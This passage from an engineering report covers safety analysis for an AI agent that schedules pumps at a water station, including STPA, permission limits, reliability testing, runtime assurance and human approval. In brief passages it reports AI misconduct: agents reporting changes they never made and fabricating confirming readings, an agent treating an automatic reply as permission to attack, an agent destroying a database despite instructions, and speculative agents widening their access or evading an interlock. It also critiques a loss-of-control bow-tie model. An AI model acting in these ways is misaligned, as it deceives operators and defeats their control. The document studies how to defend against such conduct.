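Leveson and Thomas go further and say that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. But they wrote the manual for the method, and for details of some of these comparisons they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Carlucci and colleagues don't show whether the claim holds for AI either, because they did not run the older methods on the same coding agent to see what they would miss. They rejected FMEA and fault trees, which trace an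 accident back through combinations of failures, because of the assumptions behind them.

STPA also has drawbacks. It produces long lists, such as the 250 scenarios from seven commands, and doesn't identify which entries are worth spending money on. FMEA suits equipment that wears out, such as a pump motor, for which the utility may have years of failure records. The engineer can reasonably keep the FMEA for the pumps, valve and sensors and use STPA for the agent, its operators and the way they all interact.

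### Context, affordances and permissions

A full STPA takes time, and the engineer may want a quicker check before she starts. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose one based on three things that people decide, rather than on the model's goals or capabilities.

The deployment context is where the AI works and what job it does there. An agent that transcribes old documents for an army poses little danger, whereas one that helps select targets is in a high-stakes context. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes when a malfunction would have severe effects and would be likely to spread because of complexity and lack of time. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. The pumping station is a high-stakes context because it supplies a hospital and the operator may have ten minutes to act. An agent that only summarised the station's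 maintenance reports would not be in a high-stakes context.

Affordances are the channels through which an AI can affect the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions are what it is authorised to do through them. For example, an agent may have access to a social media site but be allowed only to read posts, not publish them. Together they make up what this discussion has called the agent's authority.

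Stix and colleagues would have the engineer ask whether the job requires each affordance and what else it would make possible. The pumping agent needs electricity prices. The integrator planned to let it look them up on the internet, but a file that another program downloads every hour would work just as well. The agent needs a link to the local controller, but no email account. The ability to run programs is harder to judge, because nobody can list everything it makes possible. The STPA table has the same gap, which is a good reason to ask whether a fixed scheduling program would be enough.

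The engineer then cuts the permissions on the remaining channels to the minimum. The agent may start and stop the pumps and move the valve through the link to the local controller, but it may not change the alarm limits or the sensor's calibration. The software that receives the commands has to enforce this restriction, because an agent that is only instructed not to make a change can still make it, as Replit's customer found when he lost his database.

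All of this works without a theory of the agent's motives. Taking away the email account protects the utility equally well whether the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, is confused, or has been tricked by an attacker. But the check can't remove the dangers that come with the job. An agent allowed only to run the pumps can still overflow the tank. The engineer needs STPA for the authority left after she removes everything unnecessary.

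### Permissions that widen unnoticed

The check describes only the authority the agent has on the day of the check. Stix and colleagues expect organisations to relax tight limits in pursuit of economic gain, because the limits also make an AI less useful.

At the pumping station, this might take less than a year:

- In March, the operators are tired of nuisance alarms and let the agent silence the minor ones, including the first warning of a high tank level.
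- In June, the level sensor drifts. A contractor gives the agent access to its calibration for a weekend, and nobody takes the access away afterwards.
- In September, after months without an incident, the manager stops staffing the night shift.

Each of these decisions has a sensible reason. But together they let the agent run the pumps, alter the tank's level reading, and silence the warning when nobody is on site, and no one approved that combination.

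Carlucci and colleagues describe the same drift among AI developers. Exceptions accumulate and unused monitoring rules disappear. Because the same pressures cause all these changes, several safeguards weaken at once, but reviewers look at each change separately and seldom at their combined effect. The published safety documents that Carlucci and colleagues examined name an executive who can approve a temporary deployment before an audit is complete, but nobody whose job is to narrow a deployment again. The companies may have such a person and not say so. A utility can easily have the same imbalance, because operators will complain about access they lack but have no reason to mention access they no longer need.

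The agent may also contribute to the drift. Stix and colleagues worry that more advanced systems will persuade people to grant them wider access. An agent could do this without deceiving anyone. If it reported that a sensor was losing accuracy and offered to recalibrate it, the suggestion would be helpful, and the contractor might well accept.

Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the check at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, for example when the developer replaces the model. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors track how many exceptions exist and how old they are. By the end of September the pumping station would have three exceptions, the oldest six months old. A reviewer who saw all three on one page would be much more likely to notice the danger than the people who approved them one at a time.

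## Putting numbers on the risk

The engineer needs rough frequencies to decide which dangers in her STPA tables are worth spending money on. She can get them from failure records for the valves and switches, but not for the agent.

### Safety integrity levels

Suppose the utility installs an interlock, a separate mechanism that blocks a dangerous command or trips the equipment, whatever the controller says. Here, a float switch near the top of the tank cuts power to both pumps when the water passes 4.8 metres. The main international standard for such devices is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. It grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by an industry group, gives the bands:

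| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it cuts the accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A level applies to the whole function, from the float to the switch that cuts the power. The engineer chooses it by working backwards from the risk she will accept. If the agent would otherwise overflow the tank twice a year, and she will accept one overflow in 500 years, the interlock has to cut the rate by a factor of 1,000, which is the upper end of SIL 2.

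Strictly, these bands are for functions needed no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. Two demands a year is close enough to use the simpler figures, which somewhat overstate the accident rate if staff test the interlock every year.

A function needs more than a low failure probability to qualify for a level. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, notes that reliability figures cannot always include systematic faults, such as mistakes in a specification or program. If someone sets the float to trip at 5.2 metres in a tank 5 metres deep, it will fail every time, however good its components are. The standard therefore also sets requirements for how people design, document, test and maintain the function.

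### Standards for AI in safety functions

The current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, discourages the use of AI in safety functions. Its software part lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) explains that machine learning fits the standard badly because the standard's techniques depend on analysing how software works inside, which engineers usually can't do with a trained model. They could rely on statistical testing instead, but its use for safety software is controversial.

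Newer documents have not yet filled the gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside safety functions, non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. As Ladkin notes, it contains guidance but no requirements. A follow-up, TS 22440, is meant to add them. In April 2026, ISO/IEC was still collecting comments on a draft of TS 22440's third part, a set of worked examples.

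Voting on a third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. A draft that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment divides software into three classes. Class I is AI that developers can build and check with existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, and the draft covers it only in combination with TS 22440. Class III is AI for which nobody has identified adequate methods, and the draft does not cover it.

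The draft allows an integrity level for the hardware that runs any of the three classes, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer running a model that has no integrity level.

Engineers had similar doubts about programmable controllers in the 1980s. Lundteigen recalls them objecting that software was harder to inspect than relays, was too easy to change and could contain undetected faults for years. The first edition of IEC 61508 came out of the effort to answer these objections. So the restrictions on AI may also prove temporary, although engineers could at least read the programs in those controllers.

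For now, the engineer has good reason to use TR 5469's second arrangement, in which a conventional interlock protects equipment that the agent controls. She can then calculate the interlock's reliability in the usual way, treating the agent only as a source of dangerous commands.

### How many trials a claim needs

The integrator might argue that the agent doesn't need an interlock because it mishandles fewer than one in 10,000 dangerous situations, such as a nearly full tank on a night when electricity is cheap. The engineer can check this figure by running the agent through simulations of such situations and counting its failures.

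If the agent fails with probability p each time, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. She wants enough trials that an agent with a failure rate of p or worse would have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. This gives a simple rule:

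n ≈ 3/p.

Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if the test allows one failure. A claim of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and one in 100 takes about 300. At this confidence level, an agent with a failure rate just above the claimed one would still pass the test about one time in 20. Passing does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the agent is good enough.

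Thirty thousand trials are practical in simulation. At ten minutes each, they take 5,000 hours, or about ten days on 20 simulators. Dangerous situations arise at the station about twice a year, so the engineer would have to wait 15,000 years to observe the same number there.

Simulation can't provide enough testing to support the most ambitious claims. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed this for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Designers of flight controls often aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

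Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They calculated that if a program has run for a given time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, there is only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. Engineers know more than this about conventional software, because they can read the code and sometimes prove that it has certain properties, but with a language model they depend much more on the trials.

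The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the agent will meet at work. Thirty thousand runs of one situation provide evidence about only that situation. Trials are not independent if agents can leave notes for later agents, as happened in the AI Security Institute's live-internet runs. If the agent recognises that it is in a simulator, it may behave differently there than it would at the station.

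Ladkin describes how NASA engineers ran large numbers of randomised simulations to check a neural network that adjusted the controls of an F-15 fighter. They also kept a pilot aboard and flew the plane over a thinly populated part of the Mojave desert.

### When the result lapses

Running 30,000 trials without a failure supports a claim about one agent in one mix of situations. If the developer replaces the model, the failure rate could rise or fall. With a conventional program, the engineer could check that nobody had edited the routine that monitors the tank level, and might keep the test results for that part. Retraining can change the numbers throughout a model, so there may be no unchanged part whose results the engineer could keep. New instructions or tools can also change the agent's behaviour, even if the model stays the same.

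The agent's surroundings matter just as much. If the electricity company moves its cheap hours to a time when the tank is usually nearly full, the agent will face dangerous situations more often, and perhaps new kinds of them. An agent that reads its own log at the start of each shift also has slightly different surroundings every day.

The usual precaution after a change is regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to see whether anything has broken. IEC lists new requirements for it in the software part of the third edition. Regression testing is good at catching faults, but a small set of old tests can't re-establish a claim about rare failures. By the 3/p rule, 500 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 170. To claim one in 10,000 again, the engineer would have to repeat all 30,000 trials. If the provider replaced the model every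 month, she would spend about a third of each month waiting for results.

### Shared causes

Suppose the agent gives two dangerous commands a year and the interlock fails once in 1,000 times. Both figures are made up for illustration. If the failures are unrelated, the station will have

2 × 0.001 = 0.002 accidents a year,

or one in 500 years.

But whatever made the agent give a dangerous command may also disable the interlock. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two safeguards that were counted as independent, here the agent's judgement and the interlock. Suppose the utility had saved money by connecting the interlock to the agent's level sensor instead of a separate float. If the sensor read 0.6 metres too low, the agent would keep pumping and the interlock would not trip.

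If the two safeguards fail together in just 1 percent of cases, the rate becomes

2 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.022 accidents a year,

which is eleven times higher.

| Dangerous commands whose cause also disables the interlock | Accidents a year | One accident every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 250 years |
| 1% | 0.022 | 45 years |
| 10% | 0.2 | 5 years |

A more reliable interlock hardly helps when the safeguards can fail from the same cause. In the 1 percent case, an interlock ten times as reliable would cut the rate only from 0.022 to 0.020, while halving the share of common-cause failures would cut it to 0.012.

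Ordinary hardware has the same problem. The 61508 Association gives an example in which either of two valves can shut off a pipe, and assumes that 10 percent of a valve's failures come from causes that affect both. By its formulas, one valve alone would fail about once in 105 demands. Both would fail together about once in 950 demands, and about 90 percent of those joint failures would come from shared causes. If the valves failed independently, both would fail together about once in 8,000 demands.

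An AI agent adds a kind of common cause that valves don't have, because an agent that wants to keep pumping may look for a way around the interlock. If the agent can reach the interlock's settings over the network, the share could be far above 1 percent, and there are no failure records from which to estimate it. To show by testing that the share is below 0.1 percent, the engineer would have to issue about 3,000 dangerous commands, with the interlock still working after every one. Butler and Finelli found a similar obstacle in aircraft software. Designers sometimes combine separately written programs in the hope that they won't fail together, but experiments can't confirm that assumption for very rare failures. The engineer will usually gain more by removing a shared sensor or network connection than by estimating how often it will matter.

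### What a safeguard is worth

An engineer often has to decide whether to pay for a safeguard without knowing how likely the accident is. Break-even reasoning makes this easier by asking how much the safeguard would have to reduce the probability to be worth its price. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year and the accident would cost $500 million:

$200,000 / $500,000,000 = 0.0004.

The safeguard pays for itself, on average, if it cuts the yearly probability of the accident by 0.04 percentage points, or one in 2,500. The engineer doesn't need to know whether that probability is 1 percent or 3 percent. If she is confident it is below 0.04 percent, no safeguard at that price can pay for itself.

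At the pumping station, giving the interlock its own sensor might cut the accident rate from 0.022 to 0.002 a year. If that also cost $200,000 a year, it would be worth buying if the average accident cost at least $10 million. An overflow onto an empty road would cost much less, while a flood that injured several people could cost more. But a separate float sensor would cost far less than $200,000 a year, so the utility could justify it even for modest accidents.

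The calculation works best for losses that the utility could survive and would bear in full. A small utility that would go bankrupt from a $500 million loss should be willing to pay more than the average suggests. In practice it might pay less, because it can't lose more than it owns and the town would bear the rest.

A more basic objection is that this reasoning can justify almost anything if the imagined loss is large enough. Apollo Research valued human extinction at roughly $550 trillion for its severity scale. At that value, a $200,000 safeguard would pay for itself if it cut the yearly probability of extinction by one in 2.75 billion. Someone could claim that small a reduction for almost any safeguard, even a new lock on the control-room door. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a man out of his wallet by promising him an astronomically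 large reward.

The best reply is to ask what evidence supports the claimed reduction. An engineer can defend a cut of one in 2,500 with failure records, trials and an explanation of how the safeguard would stop the accident. Nobody can do this for a cut of one in 2.75 billion. It would be just as hard to rule out an equally small increase, since the new lock might, for example, delay an operator in an emergency. Engineers can still justify a probability as small as one in a million by multiplying several larger ones that they have measured, provided the failures are independent.

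This reply helps a utility defend its budget, but it does not settle what governments should do about the risk of extinction. The largest possible losses have the least failure data, so a rule of ignoring every risk without good data would mean ignoring all of the largest ones.

### A bow-tie model of lost control

A preprint posted in June 2026 estimates the overall chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent.

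The model is a bow-tie, a diagram that safety engineers use to show what leads to an accident and what follows from it. Loss of control is the knot in the middle. Six threats stand on the left, including power-seeking, deceptive behaviour and subverted off switches, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. On the right are six consequences, with further barriers that might limit the damage. Each threat has a starting probability, which the model multiplies by the chance that every barrier in its path fails. The threat to off switches, for example, starts at 14 percent, and its barriers fail 65, 60 and 40 percent of the time:

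0.14 × 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.40 ≈ 0.022.

The six paths add up to about 12.4 percent. The published figure is slightly higher because it comes from 1,000 runs, with each input drawn at random from a range around its central value, and some of those ranges extend further above the central value than below it.

The modeller drew the inputs from expert surveys, books and reports, but many of the numbers don't appear in those sources. For the hardware failsafe, the modeller notes that there is "no direct quote" for the range and infers it from a policy report. The 60 percent failure rate for containing an AI rests partly on role-playing games in which a person pretending to be an AI tries to talk another person into releasing it. These inputs are the modeller's guesses, so the results calculated from them are not measurements of the risk.

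The interval is also misleadingly narrow, because each run draws the inputs separately and a high value for one tends to cancel a low value for another. If the modeller was too optimistic or too pessimistic throughout, the errors would not cancel. Setting every input to the low end of its range gives about 4 percent, and setting them all to the high end gives about 30 percent.

The model also treats the barriers as independent, as the preprint acknowledges, but an AI that can disable one off switch might well be able to disable the next. If the barriers on each path failed together as often as their individual probabilities allow, the central estimate would rise to about 38 percent. The preprint's result agrees with expert estimates, but this adds little support because some of the same experts supplied the inputs.

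The preprint makes a more serious mistake with its severity score of 1.85 out of 10. It presents the score as the expected harm once control has been lost, and concludes that the barriers would keep the average outcome low to moderate. But the formula already multiplies the harm by the 12.8 percent chance of losing control. Without that step, the score would be about 14 on a scale that ends at 10, so the 1.85 figure is no evidence that a loss of control would be mild.

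A bow-tie can still be useful for a smaller event. The engineer could put "tank overflows" in the middle and test the barriers herself, for instance by lifting the float once a month to see whether the pumps stop. In the preprint's sensitivity test, the result depended most on the six starting probabilities and varied between about 8 and 18 percent as they changed. The engineer could use a similar result to decide which figures to measure first, but nobody can repeatedly test the chance that an AI will seek power by 2070.

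### Assessments without likelihoods

The US government's first assessments of AI risk to infrastructure left out numbers that readers needed. An executive order had required the agencies responsible for power, water and other sectors to submit them by January 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 17 of the assessments in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and found that none measured both the size of the possible harm and its probability. Without measuring the level of risk, the agencies could not fully match their safeguards to it. FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government’s AI risk assessments, watchdog says* adds that 16 of the 17 did consider potential risks.

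They had some excuse, because they had 90 days for the work and GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's initial guidance did not fully cover what a good assessment needs. The department issued a new template in August 2024 that still did not fully address likelihood. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to fix the guidance, but the recommendation remained open as of February 2026, with completion expected by 31 March 2027.

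An assessment can give a wide range for the probability of an AI accident in a water system and state what the range depends on. This would help answer an agency that might object that nobody knows the probability, and that requiring numbers will produce guesses like those in the bow-tie model. For the pumping station, the assessment could put the accident rate between one in 45 years and one in 500, depending on whether the interlock shares a sensor with the agent. An inspector could check for a shared sensor in an afternoon.

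## Design decisions that limit what the AI can do

The engineer can reduce the risk at the pumping station without knowing exactly how large it is, because much of it depends on what she lets the agent access. Government agencies have published advice on most of these choices. The December 2025 principles from CISA and its partners cover AI in operational technology. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) wrote with CISA and four other agencies, covers AI agents. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

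CISA writes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false data. ASD's ACSC tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. These are the agencies' judgements, and neither document reports tests of agents in plants. The ACSC's guide is mainly about office IT, where people can often restore a deleted file. Its caution applies more strongly to physical equipment such as pumps, where mistakes can be harder to undo.

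Running the pumps that supply a hospital is not a low-risk task. The engineer can either drop the agent or change its task so that its mistakes do little harm.

### Whether the station needs AI

CISA advises operators to ask whether an established technology would do the job before they consider AI. At the station, the alternative is a timer that fills the tank when electricity is cheap. Suppose the station spends $100,000 a year on electricity, and the timer would save $15,000 while the agent would save $20,000. The agent's extra $5,000 a year has to cover its subscription, testing and any additional safeguards. The timer is probably the better choice for a single station with fixed cheap hours. The agent is easier to justify if prices change every half hour, or if the utility can share the development costs among thirty stations.

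CISA illustrates the assessment with an imaginary organisation that wants AI to predict generator failures. The organisation decides in advance that the system should detect failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25 percent and cut maintenance costs by 15 percent. Setting these targets first makes it harder to keep a system that misses them. But none of the targets involves comparing the AI with a simpler tool, so a utility that copied them might credit the AI with savings that a cheap vibration sensor would also have made.

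A utility can also acquire AI without deciding to. Some control devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. CISA recommends contracts that make suppliers disclose such features and let the operator switch them off.

### Advice or action

Suppose the utility has thirty stations and still wants the agent. In the most cautious arrangement, the agent proposes a pumping schedule and an operator enters it. This takes staff time every day, and the schedule may be out of date by noon. Google's data-centre operators found a similar arrangement laborious.

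Speed is another common reason to give AI more authority, especially in defending against cyberattacks. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes John Harmon of the software company Elastic, whose research found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of Nextron Systems says an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline can still take an hour. Harmon, whose company sells tools for this work, would still keep people in charge of critical decisions.

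Some of that hour is useful, since somebody has to find out whether the hospital can manage without the pumps. An agent with authority to disconnect the plant could cause an outage in response to a false alarm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises defenders to rank their possible actions by risk and automate the least risky first, often those that only give a person advice, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. At the water utility, an agent might block a suspicious login within seconds, since a mistake would only inconvenience a contractor, but leave the decision to disconnect the pumps to the shift operator. Roth's answer to faster attacks is to remove every feature, connection and long-lived password that nobody needs, which doesn't require giving AI any authority.

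Some physical dangers develop too fast for a person to respond to. Engineers have long handled these with relays and float switches, which react faster than a language model and are much easier to test. So the need for a fast response is a good reason to automate, but seldom a good reason to use an AI agent.

ASD's ACSC recommends increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures. The utility could use the agent as an adviser for a year and compare its schedules with what the operators would have done. This would cost at most the $5,000 the agent might have saved at each station.

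### The connection into the plant

The integrator planned to give the agent a permanent link to the plant's network. CISA prefers a design in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no standing access to the network. A data diode can enforce this in hardware. It has a transmitter on the plant's side, a receiver on the other, and no component that could carry a signal back.

The diode costs money, and engineers outside the plant can no longer log in through that link to fix faults. It may also delay the agent's readings further, so the station can't rely on the agent to notice that the tank is full.

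If the agent is going to set the schedule, it has to send data back into the plant, but the engineer can strictly limit what it sends. Each evening the agent could write a file with 144 entries, one for every ten minutes of the next day, each giving the number of pumps to run (0, 1 or 2). A small program at the edge of the plant's network would reject a file in any other form, so the agent couldn't use the file to deliver a program or change an alarm limit.

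Cutting the agent's commands from five to one reduces the STPA table from 20 cells to four. The local controller now operates the valve and always opens it fully before starting a pump. As a result, the utility loses some of the savings from reacting to prices during the day, but it could recover part of them by accepting a new file every few hours.

### Limits on each command

A correctly formatted file can still be dangerous. A schedule of 144 twos would overflow the tank, and 144 zeros would empty it. The program that receives the file should therefore calculate the resulting tank levels, using cautious assumptions about demand, and reject any schedule that would take them outside a set range.

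In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested limits of this kind on real equipment. At the Korea Institute of Energy Research, they let language-model agents change settings on a plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Every command passed through a separate program, which checked that the agent was allowed to change that setting, that the new value was within range, and that no person had recently made a change. The program also limited the size of each change, the total change and how often the agent could make changes. It then wrote the value to the plant, read it back and recorded the result.

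The agents sent this program 61 commands in 14 runs, and it rejected 25. Of those, 15 were for a setting the agent had no permission to change, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The agents still brought the plant to its target in 12 of the 14 runs.

Joo and Kim hadn't told the agents which setting they could change, so the refusals are not evidence of disobedience. In 11 cases, an agent tried to adjust the chilled water, which, according to the plant's documentation, should be adjusted together with the permitted setting. An agent can therefore exceed its authority by following sound engineering advice.

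The agents controlled the pumps more reliably than they reported what they had done. In at least four runs, they reported changes that they had not made. One agent sent no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes, and for four of these it gave readings that seemed to confirm the change. An operator at the station should therefore be able to check what the pumps did in the local controller's records, rather than rely on the agent's account. ASD's ACSC also advises running agents where they can't write to the logs.

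The limits also restricted legitimate work. In one task, the target was to warm the chamber by 0.6 degrees, but the limit on total change allowed a rise of only about 0.5. That was within the target band, which started at 0.3, but a stricter limit might have made the task impossible. The experiment shows that an agent can do useful work inside tight limits. It is weak evidence about whether the limits would hold against an agent that tried to get round them, since Joo and Kim don't report any such attempt.

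Researchers are exploring more elaborate checks. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes agents that plan a response to a plant fault. Each plan must pass a simulation and a check against interlocks and operating limits before it is carried out. If no plan passes, the plant switches to a safe fallback. This process takes time, so it suits slow problems, such as a tank gradually filling, better than fast ones, such as a short circuit.

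Permissions need limits too. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and has permission to write to any file. A user asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall's logs, and the agent deletes the evidence of what has passed through the firewall. The guide recommends giving an agent only the access its task needs, checking that access at every request, and using credentials that expire when the job is done. An expiring credential would have ended the agent's access to the level sensor's calibration after the contractor's weekend visit. These limits add administration, and a credential that expires at a bad moment may delay legitimate work.

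### Approval by a person

CISA's guide advises operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. The guide from ASD's ACSC says that a person should approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and that the system's designers or operators must decide which actions these are. If the agent made that decision, it could avoid scrutiny by classifying a dangerous action as routine.

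Approval works only if the person notices bad proposals. People tend to accept an automated aid's recommendations even when other evidence contradicts them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions attributed to an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but about 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from about 80 percent to about 20 percent.

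Even the experienced group missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. A safety function at the lowest integrity level, SIL 1, may fail at most one time in ten. The comparison is rough, because classifying a mammogram is harder than seeing that a schedule will overfill a tank. Still, when the engineer calculates the accident rate, she should give human approval little credit for preventing accidents.

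Human approval is a weaker safeguard when requests are frequent. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the alerts they saw when prescribing. Many overrides were reasonable because the alerts were irrelevant, but people who see many irrelevant alerts also learn to dismiss alerts without reading them. An agent that asked for approval of one command a minute would make 480 requests in an eight-hour shift. Reviewing each for 15 seconds would take two hours, and the operator would soon approve them without reading them.

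One schedule a day is much easier to review. The operator should see it as a graph of the expected tank level, drawn by a separate program so that the agent can't present it flatteringly. If the operator doesn't answer, the old schedule or the conventional controls should stay in place. In the AI Security Institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply as permission to attack.

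The approver also needs to know how to run the station, and using AI may erode that knowledge. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, examined four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In procedures done without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards. Changes in patients or workload between the two periods might explain part of the fall.

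People who rely on automation may lose the ability to judge what a system is doing before they lose the manual skill to operate it. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' manual control had mostly survived years of automation, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failures. Similarly, a water operator may remember how to start a pump but lose the ability to judge when to start it.

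None of these studies took place in a waterworks, but their findings are broadly consistent with what happened at FirstEnergy and on Lion Air flight 610. Human approval is most useful for rare decisions that can wait, such as changing the tank's limits or returning control to the agent after a fault. It can't be relied on to keep water in the tank in the middle of the night.

### A controller that takes over in time

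In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned him to pull up and his instructor shouted three times over the radio, but neither woke him. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism monitors a controller and overrides any command that would make the system unsafe. The controller can be a person, a conventional program or an AI, because the mechanism doesn't depend on how the controller reaches its decisions.

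The best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as about twenty years old at the time and as intended for process control. It has three parts:

- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. Here, this is the agent's schedule.
- The baseline controller is simple enough to verify. Here, it starts the pumps when the tank falls to 2.5 metres and stops them at 4.
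- The decision module chooses which of the two is in charge. Engineers verify it in advance, like the baseline controller.

The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller before the tank is full, while that controller can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash.

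Suppose the baseline controller needs ten minutes to stop the inflow, because it slows the pumps gradually to avoid a pressure surge in the pipe. With one pump running on a quiet night, the level rises 0.02 metres a minute. If the inflow continued at the full rate for the whole ten minutes, the tank would gain

0.02 × 10 = 0.2 metres,

so the switch must come by 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 metres. In general,

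latest switching level = tank height − (rate of rise × stopping time) − margin for sensor error.

| Situation | Rise per minute | Time to stop | Sensor margin | Latest switching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pump | 0.02 m | 10 min | none | 4.8 m |
| Both pumps | 0.05 m | 10 min | none | 4.5 m |
| Both pumps, sensor may read 0.1 m low | 0.05 m | 10 min | 0.1 m | 4.4 m |
| Both pumps, faster stop | 0.05 m | 4 min | 0.1 m | 4.7 m |

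A switch at 4.8 metres is too late if the schedule can start the second pump at 4.7. At that point the level is still below the limit, but the tank will overflow unless something else cuts the power. The engineer should therefore use the fastest rise the agent can cause to set the switch, which gives 4.4 metres. This would also have dealt with the agent's mistake about the public holiday.

This protection limits the agent's freedom. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that an uncertified controller in a Simplex design can operate only within the region from which its backup can certainly recover. At the station, this lowers the top of the working range from 4.5 to 4.4 metres and reduces usable storage by 4 percent. A baseline controller that stopped the inflow in four minutes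 would allow a switch at 4.7 metres, but might need better valves.

Control could also switch back and forth whenever the level hovered around 4.4 metres, which would wear out the pumps. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, in which the backup keeps control until the system meets a set condition. In this example, the baseline controller could stay in charge until the tank is below 4 metres and an operator has found out why it took over. If it took over unnecessarily at two in the morning, the agent's savings would stop until someone investigated.

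Runtime assurance also solves much of the problem of new model versions. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to re-verify the safety mechanism when the main controller changes. If the developer replaces the model, the switching level is still 4.4 metres, and the engineer doesn't need 30,000 new trials to support her claim about overflow. She still needs some confidence in the agent, because if a new version sends commands that would overfill the tank every night instead of twice a year, the decision module has many more chances to fail.

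The method has been adapted to cases where the backup controller is hard to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. This might be necessary for a group of robots, though not for a water tank. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes a similar arrangement as a goal for future research. The model would choose targets or operating modes, and a certified layer would ultimately determine what the equipment does.

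Runtime assurance protects only against dangers that the decision module can measure. The module can calculate when the tank will overflow, but it can't detect that a technician has a hand inside a pump. Technicians ordinarily guard against this danger by switching off the pump's electrical supply and padlocking the switch. This takes a few minutes per job, and no command from the agent can open the padlock.

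### The last safeguard

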